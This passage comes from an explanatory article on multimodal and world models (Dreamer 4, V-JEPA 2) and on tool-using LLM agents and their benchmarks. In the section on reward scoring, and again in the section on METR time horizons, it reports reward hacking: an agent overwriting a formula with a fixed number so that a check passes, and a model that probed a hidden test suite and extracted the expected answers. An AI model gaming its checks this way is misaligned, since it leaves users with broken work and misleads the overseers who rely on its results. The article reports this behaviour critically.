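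Spiegel argues that training that pulls matched pairs towards a single point misrepresents how they are related, because a picture has many correct captions and an instruction has many correct movements. Newer systems have relaxed this, but they still encode everything into a common space and use separate decoders to turn the vectors into words or pixels. Spiegel expects concepts to become inconsistent between decoders, because each decoder learns from its own task. RealUnify gives him some support, since a network that can name the right object and then draws the wrong one does not have a single, coherent concept of what the user wants.

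Spiegel also thinks the division into text, images and actions is artificial. People read, look and speak with overlapping faculties, and he suggests that vision-language models miscount the letters in a word partly because they can't see what they write. He would process text, pictures and video with one perception system, produce writing and movement with one action system, and let any specialisation develop through interaction with an environment.

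The evidence here gives Spiegel less support. When Wu and colleagues used the same weights for everything, drawing got worse, and giving it separate weights fixed the problem. Shukor and colleagues removed the vision encoder, the most obvious part added to join vision to language, and gained less than a point on their benchmarks. They also trained networks with eight experts per layer and let the network learn which expert should handle each token. The experts specialised largely by type of data in the first and last layers and were shared more across types in the middle. These networks did better than ones in which the researchers had assigned the experts by hand. This is the emergent specialisation that Spiegel hopes for, but it came from ordinary training on text and pictures, without a body or an environment.

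His most serious objection is that such networks learn finished concepts from human data and don't learn to form new ones from a few examples. None of these experiments tests this objection, because they score networks on familiar kinds of pictures and text. A fair test would give the network unfamiliar physical problems and require it to act, with robot movements among its outputs.

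## World models: learning to predict what happens next

A system facing an unfamiliar physical problem can learn by trying things, but some mistakes are expensive. A robot that opens the filling valve too far may flood the kitchen. With a world model, it could compare the likely results first. In the narrow sense common in reinforcement learning, such a model is a learned estimate of

p(next state | state, action),

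the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action taken. Many researchers use the term more loosely. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, contrast the narrow definition with a broader one that covers general-purpose simulators. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. An ordinary image encoder might qualify under that definition. The narrow one is easier to test, because anyone can compare the predictions with what happens.

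An agent rarely has access to the whole state. The tenant's camera shows the pressure gauge but not the leaking joint inside the wall. Zidan and colleagues therefore add a step. The model first infers a state sₜ from the history hₜ, which contains all observations and actions so far, and then predicts from that state:

sₜ ~ q(sₜ | hₜ), then sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and aₜ is the action. If the pressure has fallen steadily for three weeks, a good model will include a probable leak in sₜ, although no camera has recorded one.

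### Comparing imagined outcomes

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses an environment small enough to plan in by hand. An agent can move left or right along a row of five cells, numbered −2 to 2. A move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. From either end, a successful move outwards takes the agent back to cell 0. Suppose that moves to the right succeed 90% of the time and moves to the left 60%. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach one of the ends, then return to cell 0 on the next move.

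With a correct world model, the agent can compare its plans before moving. If it keeps going left, failures on the way to cell −2 only delay it, but it gets only one attempt at the final jump, so the plan succeeds 60% of the time. Going right succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent had only three moves, all three would have to work, and the chance of success would be 0.6³, or 22%, going left and 0.9³, or 73%, going right. It should go right in both cases.

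If the position sensor goes blank for two moves to the right, the model gives a probability of 81% for cell 2, 18% for cell 1 and 1% for cell 0. The next reading rules out any cells that conflict with it.

Planning quickly gets harder as the horizon grows. With two possible actions at each move, there are 1,024 possible ten-move plans, and every further move doubles the number, so larger systems try out a sample of plans or train a policy in advance. Each step of a long prediction also depends on the steps before it. A model that gets each step right with 99% probability, and never recovers from a mistake, will be right after 100 steps only 37% of the time. The builders' choice of what the model has to predict affects which errors build up.

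### Dreamer: practice in imagination

Programs in the Dreamer family compress what the agent sees into a compact, or latent, state, predict how that state will change, and train a policy on the predictions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Dreamer 3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. It learned by playing for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours.

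A half-trained robot can't safely practise for as long as it would need to learn. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings, in three phases.

First, it learns the world model. A tokenizer, trained by restoring frames with up to 90% of their patches missing, compresses each video frame into vectors. A dynamics model then learns to predict the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It generates this prediction by removing noise, much as Transfusion does with pictures.

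In the second phase, the researchers add a task label, such as "mine iron ore". The network learns to predict the human player's next action and the reward, which depends on whether the recording shows the player completing the task.

The third phase is reinforcement learning without the game. Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next state, and a small output network predicts the reward. The cycle then repeats. Another output network estimates the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come, including reward beyond the end of the imagined sequence. While the episode continues, its training target is

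Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁].

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ is the value estimate. λ sets how much weight the imagined continuation gets relative to the estimate, and γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards. Training makes the chosen action more likely if Rₜ is higher than vₜ and less likely if it is lower. A penalty keeps the policy close to human behaviour. At 20 actions a second, a reward 11.5 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, so the method suits short tasks.

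Dreamer 4's tokenizer discards fine visual detail, and its context holds only the last 9.6 seconds. Its predictions are weakest on small details, and items in the player's inventory can become unclear or change over time. Slight flaws can also grow, because each predicted frame becomes input for the next. Hafner and colleagues reduced this problem by having the network predict the clean frame directly, instead of the usual direction from noise to picture. With this change, the finished model's measured distance from real footage fell from 124 to 57. They also trained the dynamics model on an unselected sample of recordings, because a model trained mainly on successful ones could learn that attempts usually succeed.

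### Diamonds from recordings

The recordings contained 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors. In the test, each agent played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained the item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
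|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, imitating 270,000 hours of web video | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8 | 26.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7 | 46.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 62.9 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination | 90.1 | 66.7 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes is a small number, and even if practice in imagination made no difference, one of the last two agents would get all seven about once in 64 tries. The gap in iron pickaxes is far too large to be due to chance, and Dreamer 4 also got them sooner, after 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. VPT did poorly partly because it received no task labels. A later version that practised in the game for 194,000 hours did obtain diamonds.

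The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 steps, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. It had to work out how to do each step, but not which step came next.

Hafner and colleagues also ran the imitation agents without task labels, which makes it possible to test whether the labels and the world model interact. For iron pickaxes, the agent with neither scored 0.0%. Labels alone gave 0.6%, the world model alone 0.1% and the two together 16.9%. The interaction term is 16.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.0 = 16.2 points, so nearly all the success came from the combination. For iron ore the term is 18 points, but if each addition had multiplied the odds of success by the same factor with or without the other, the combination would have reached 73%, more than the 62.9% it achieved. For iron ingots, the step between ore and pickaxes, the combination exceeded both the additive and the odds-based predictions.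 A goal and a world model can therefore make each other much more useful, at least when people supply the goals.

The world model learned most of what it knows from video without recorded actions. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 hours of the video, the model kept 85% of the benefit of action data on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another. This matters for robots because recordings of their actions are much harder to find than video.

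### JEPA: predicting representations

A model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf on a tree will be, even though leaves move unpredictably and few plans depend on them. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts only the vectors that an encoder produces from the picture. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video.

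The training software hides parts of a clip. An encoder E turns the visible part, x, into vectors, and a predictor P estimates the vectors of the hidden parts. A second encoder, Ē, receives the whole clip, y, and supplies the correct answer. The loss is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences, where Δ marks the hidden positions. The danger is collapse. If both encoders gave the same vector for every clip, the loss would be zero and the model useless. To prevent this, the training procedure never adjusts Ē to reduce the loss, and instead sets its weights to a running average of E's.

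That stage teaches the model how scenes develop, but not what a robot's actions do. In the next stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included failures and had no task labels or rewards. The predictor receives the frames so far and the arm's positions and movements, and predicts the vectors of the next frame.

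A person provides a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for the action whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded photograph. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws 800 candidate actions at random, keeps the best, draws new candidates around them and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning each action takes about 16 seconds. In one test, the movement the model scored highest was about 5 centimetres when the correct one was 10. It was in the right direction, though, and the arm can cover the remaining distance later because it replans after every movement.

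The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They used unfamiliar objects and ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared the system with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a network that turns camera images and an instruction or goal directly into robot movements. The figures are percentages of successful trials, averaged over both laboratories.

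| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65 / 25 | 15 / 0 |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75 / 75 | 15 / 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80 / 65 | 15 / 10 |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so differences of 10 or 15 points mean little. Picking up and placing a cup even had a higher success rate than grasping one, though it includes a grasp. But the robot also had more guidance on that task, because the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked throughout, because the robot's base was often out of view and the model then had trouble inferring which way the arm moved.

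A JEPA planner cannot recover a detail that the encoder left out, even if the task needs it. Errors also build up in the predicted vectors with each step further ahead. Training on two-step predictions helps, but the planner still needed intermediate photographs, which shows that its predictions were reliable only a short way ahead.

Assran and colleagues also connected the video encoder to a language model. The combined system scored highest among systems of about 8 billion weights on several tests of questions about video, even though the encoder had learned without any text. A world model's encoder can therefore serve as an LLM's sensory model. However, the system that answered questions was separate from the one that moved the arm, which accepted goals only as photographs.

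### Simulators that predict the frames

Generative simulators predict the picture itself. Examples include Google DeepMind's Genie 3, Nvidia's Cosmos, and Oasis, which is a playable imitation of Minecraft. Dreamer 4 overlaps with this group because it can turn its compact states back into frames and a person can play inside it. These models preserve more of the visible scene than JEPA does, and people can inspect their predictions. They mostly lose information about things that are out of view. Oasis, for example, has a context of 1.6 seconds, so it has no record of anything that left the screen before then.

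A realistic picture may also show the wrong consequence of an action. Hafner and colleagues asked a human player to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several Minecraft simulators. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player had not built. This was plausible, because walls in Minecraft videos usually get finished, but it did not follow from the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer 4 and also chose the tasks, which may have favoured their model, though the gap is wide.

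Cosmos gave similar results on a real robot. Assran and colleagues adapted it to the arm and used it for planning in the same way as V-JEPA 2. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, but it succeeded in only 80% of reaching trials and never grasped or placed the cup. Each action took four minutes to plan, even though the planner compared a tenth as many candidates as it did with V-JEPA 2. This was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so more experienced users might get better results. Experience is less likely to remove the speed difference, because a simulator has to generate every possible future it considers in far more detail than the planner needs.

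### Does an agent need a separate world model?

Gato and most VLAs map observations to actions without a separate world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this approach in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at it instead of representing it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent necessarily learns a world model, even if its builders never gave it one.

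Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with fixed probabilities that the agent can't change. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy. It can take on goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or of alternatives between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

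P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

The proof shows how to extract the model by questioning the agent. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a move to the right from cell 0 succeeds in the five-cell row. She gives the agent a choice of two goals. One is to move left first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to move right from cell 0. The other is to move right first and then succeed more than k times in ten such attempts. The agent can't affect how often the attempts succeed, so it should pick the more likely goal, and its first move reveals which one it picked. If the true rate is 90%, the chance of more than eight successes is 74%, so a perfect agent moves right when k is 8. The chance of nine or fewer is 65%, so it moves left when k is 9. The switch at 9 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.9. The investigator recovers the whole transition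 table by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem limits the error to

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points. Even if the agent guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 13.4 points. Deeper goals reduce the error further. But for a rare event with p = 0.001, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be wrong by nearly five times the true value, so it might know almost nothing about such events.

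Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. For example, an agent whose goal is to move right on the next step should press right whether that works 90% of the time or 10%. They then tested their method for recovering the probabilities in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

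Cifuentes drops two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't observe the full state, but it is then harder to interpret. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. After the first step it can move at random and still be optimal, if delay carries no penalty. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

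Cifuentes's analysis shows how much the theorem depends on its choice of goals. These goals come close to testing an agent directly on transition probabilities, and an agent could be very useful without passing such a test. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent uses the knowledge in its policy to plan, or can apply it to anything else. No one has shown that an existing language model meets the theorem's premises in an open, changing world.

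Zhu points out that text gives language models a chance to learn some dynamics. Completing "she opened the valve, so the pressure" is practice in predicting consequences, and completing "the pressure rose because she" is practice in inferring actions. Researchers have also recovered the position on a game board from a network's internal activations. But Richens and colleagues distinguish between representing the present state and predicting the next one, and a network that represents the present state well may still predict the next one badly.

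*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, shows that a network can perform well without learning an accurate map. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi routes. The networks almost always gave valid turns, but the map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, and the networks became unreliable when the researchers forced detours.

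This doesn't contradict the theorem. On a fixed street map, each turn leads to one particular corner, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent that met the theorem's premises would therefore represent every street correctly. The taxi networks had learned a much narrower task, and the detours tested knowledge that task had not required. Richens and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, since agents have to learn the dynamics anyway. But the theorem is equally compatible with training a single network on a much wider range of goals until an accurate model forms inside it.

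## Turning a language model into an agent that uses tools

In agents that consist only of a language model and a harness, the skill with tools comes largely from how developers trained the model.

### One turn of the loop

A landlord keeps a building's monthly heating costs in cells B2 to B13 of a spreadsheet, with the annual total in B14. The total looks too low, so she asks an agent to find and fix the mistake.

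The harness first assembles the model's context, which contains the developer's instructions, the landlord's request and descriptions of two tools, one that reads cells and one that writes to them. The model generates tokens as usual, and these form a structured request to read B2 to B14 with any formulas. The harness detects the request, runs the spreadsheet software and completes the first turn by appending the result to the context: twelve monthly figures, a total of 3,410 and the formula =SUM(B2:B12).

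The model now continues from the longer context. The formula stops one row early and leaves out December's 310, so the model calls the writing tool to put =SUM(B2:B13) into B14. The harness does this and returns the new total, 3,720. A careful agent would read the column again to check that nothing else had changed. When the model answers without a tool call, the harness passes the answer to the landlord and the loop ends.

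Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ).

The policy π picks an action aₜ based on the history hₜ, the environment E returns an observation oₜ, and ⊕ appends both to the history. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the agent learns about the spreadsheet is stored only in the history and in the files it changes. The history grows with each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model has to process 300,000 tokens by turn 300, and eventually the harness has to drop or condense some of them.

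### How models learned to call tools

The first method added tools without changing the model's general training. MRKL, a design that AI21 Labs published in 2022, used a router to send each request to a language model or to a specialised module such as a calculator. ReAct, from researchers at Princeton and Google the same year, had the model choose its own actions. Its prompt contained a few worked examples that cycled through a line of reasoning, an action and the action's result, and the model continued the pattern on a new problem. This needs no further training, but it relies on the model copying a format, and Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* that LLMs are quite sensitive to small differences in prompt wording.

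Toolformer, which Meta presented in 2023, put the skill into the weights. The researchers had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. The rule was to keep a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the error without the result, either with no call or with the call alone, whichever is lower. τ is the minimum improvement required to keep a call. In the sentence "the twelve months came to 3,720", a calculator's result just before the number would greatly reduce the error, but a calendar's would not. The researchers then trained the model further on the text with the useful calls left in. Toolformer could thus produce its own training examples from a handful of demonstrations. But the method evaluated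 each call separately by its effect on the next few words, so the training examples included no chains of calls where the second depends on the first.

Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The developers give the model a complete task and a copy of the environment, let it make several attempts, and have a program score the final result. For each attempt, the simplest form of training changes the weights in proportion to

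(R − R̄) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

R is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more likely. If two of eight attempts fix the spreadsheet, R̄ is 0.25. Training multiplies this gradient by 0.75 for every action in the two successful attempts and by −0.25 for every action in the six failures. It leaves out the tool results because the model did not write them.

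Training with rewards teaches a model some things that examples rarely contain. Demonstrations mostly show people who know what they are doing, whereas an agent in training often makes mistakes, and attempts that recover from them earn a reward. The model also learns when a tool call would waste time. According to Plaat and colleagues, agents' interactions could also relieve the shortage of new training data, provided that people or software validate and filter what the agents produce.

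The method depends on that scoring program. If the program for the spreadsheet task only checks that B14 equals 3,720, an agent can earn full reward by typing "3720" over the formula, which leaves the landlord with a total that no longer updates. A better program changes one of the monthly figures and checks that the total changes to match. Such loopholes are common. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found it submitting code designed to reveal information about a hidden test suite. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

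RL has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check a solution. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, gives an example of the resulting gap between the two kinds of work. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

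### The arithmetic of long tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Much of this difficulty arises because errors build up over many steps, as they do in a world model's long predictions. If the steps are independent and no mistake can be repaired, an agent with reliability p per step completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It completes 50 steps 61% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and 95% of the time at 99.9%. One strong model averages 318 steps on a benchmark described below. At 99% reliability, an agent would complete that many steps only 4% of the time.

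The same arithmetic slows down training. With a success rate of 4%, all eight attempts at a task fail about 72% of the time. R − R̄ is then zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers can get around this by using easier tasks or rewarding partial progress, though an agent may learn to exploit each added reward.

But a mistake doesn't have to be final. Suppose an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong notices and repairs the damage with probability r at each step. After n steps it is on the right track with probability

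r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)](1 − r − e)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't depend on the length of the task, and the second shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The table shows the result for e = 1%.

| Steps | No repair | 2% chance of repair per step | 20% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 74% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 67% | 95% |

An agent that repairs its mistakes fairly quickly can therefore manage very long tasks, even though its individual steps are no more reliable than before. The formula overestimates how well real agents do, because some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong total to the tenants, can't be undone. Errors can also become harder to repair with time, as later work builds on them.

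### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides the clearest evidence that the connection between the parts matters as well as the parts themselves. An agent plays unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the agent solved 60% of the games.

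ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when the conversation gets too long (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
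|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. When both are at maximum effort, the gain is 35.9 points. The better result also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

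OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the same conclusion.

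ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model faces the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

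Astra with the Provider Adapter scores higher than Astra with the minimal harness, so it clearly passes the weakest of the three tests for a joined system. It also passes the interaction test, but that test is too easy here because context-management software can't play a game without a model. The software scores roughly zero by itself, so any improvement it brings counts as interaction. The interaction term is about 37 points, using the best score in each harness.

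The strongest test requires the combined system to succeed where every part alone scores zero. The overall scores can't show this, since Astra already did fairly well with the Standard harness. OpenAI's example of one public game comes closer. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol solved all six with the new settings. However, this is a single game, and the leaderboard doesn't establish that those models would have kept failing with more attempts.

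OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and the Standard harness removes it. The 37-point gain may therefore reflect the harm done by a poor harness more than any special benefit of a good one. Either way, the lesson for someone building a combined system is that a model can look incapable when the software around it loses what the model has found out.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and built a program that checked its predictions against what happened. The agent was making its own tools, including small world models. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

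### When more agents help

Connecting several agents to one another might help more than only connecting a model to tools. Kim and colleagues tested this with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same. Teams had up to four agents, which shared the same total iteration limit as a single agent, so a team couldn't do better just by working longer.

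The teams worked in one of four ways: the agents worked separately and had their outputs joined at the end, worked under a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or combined a coordinator with discussion. The table gives average success rates in percent for a single agent and two of these arrangements. Some of the rates are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

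| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' research) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |

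In finance, the coordinated team achieved a relative improvement of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, separate agents did 70% worse than one agent, and even the best type of team did 39% worse. Averaged over all benchmarks and types of team, performance fell by 0.3%.

The records of individual runs suggest why. A financial question often divides naturally, so one agent can go through company filings while another covers the news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into the grid and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and left the only necessary work to a third. Because the budget was fixed, the messages between agents left less of it for the task. Each message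 is also a summary, so the agent that acts has less information than a single agent would.

Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their data can't fully separate this from the explanation based on whether tasks can be divided, because PlanCraft is strictly sequential and single agents also succeeded more than 45% of the time on it. The statistical model behind the rule is weak. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, and a much simpler version without any measure of coordination accounts for 36%. The full model is better at choosing the best arrangement, which it did correctly for 87% of held-out configurations. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little. The contrast between finance and crafting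 is much too large to dismiss on those grounds.

The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because their outputs were simply joined together, with no comparison or vote. Better designs may do better, but there are also limits to team size. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

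### Whole workflows on a computer

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test agents on complete pieces of office and professional work. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. For an expense claim, the agent must read a guideline, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges, find an employee number in an old report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. The agent receives screenshots and acts through the mouse, the keyboard or code.

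The benchmark's two scores give very different impressions. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the final result meets, while the full completion score requires all of them.

| Model (limit of 500 steps) | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
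| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the earlier OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Long tasks are much harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of the models plotted completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

The steps are far from independent, though. If an agent had an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them in about one task in ten million. Opus 4.8 passes them all in one task in five. Its successes must come in clusters, partly because some tasks are easier than others and partly because one early misunderstanding can make it fail many checkpoints.

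The agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they could have asked the simulated user, and rarely because they couldn't click a button or write code. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule, but the agent kept following the old rule. The agents also did little to fix their mistakes. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's effort, and agents sometimes noticed a problem without changing their plan, so r in the formula above was low. The XLANG team expects better monitoring and self-repair to improve performance disproportionately, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

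Timing also caused failures. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up window moves across the screen. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. More reasoning makes this worse if it delays the click. A person closes the window without thinking about it. Only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for the agents.

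These results come from models released by June 2026. Newer models have presumably improved on them, and OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as the best computer-use model in the world. Scores in later papers may not be directly comparable with these because the set-up may differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses an 82-task offline subset, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives agents a command line as well as the screen. A partial score is also not comparable with another model's full-completion score.

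### How long a task an agent can finish

METR combines many results into a single number. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the human time t, which amounts to

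P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^β].

H is the horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that H had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about one working week for the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It takes these figures from The Information, so they are at best second-hand.

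An agent with a 50% horizon of a week fails half of week-long tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can replace an employee for a week. If failures struck at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Someone relying on the agent would probably care about the 99% horizon.

The measurements are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the earlier suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. The horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating.

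The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon also describes mostly software tasks. OSWorld 2.0's short but difficult tasks show that the time a human needs is a poorer guide to difficulty when the work requires quick perception.

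### How much of the claim has come true

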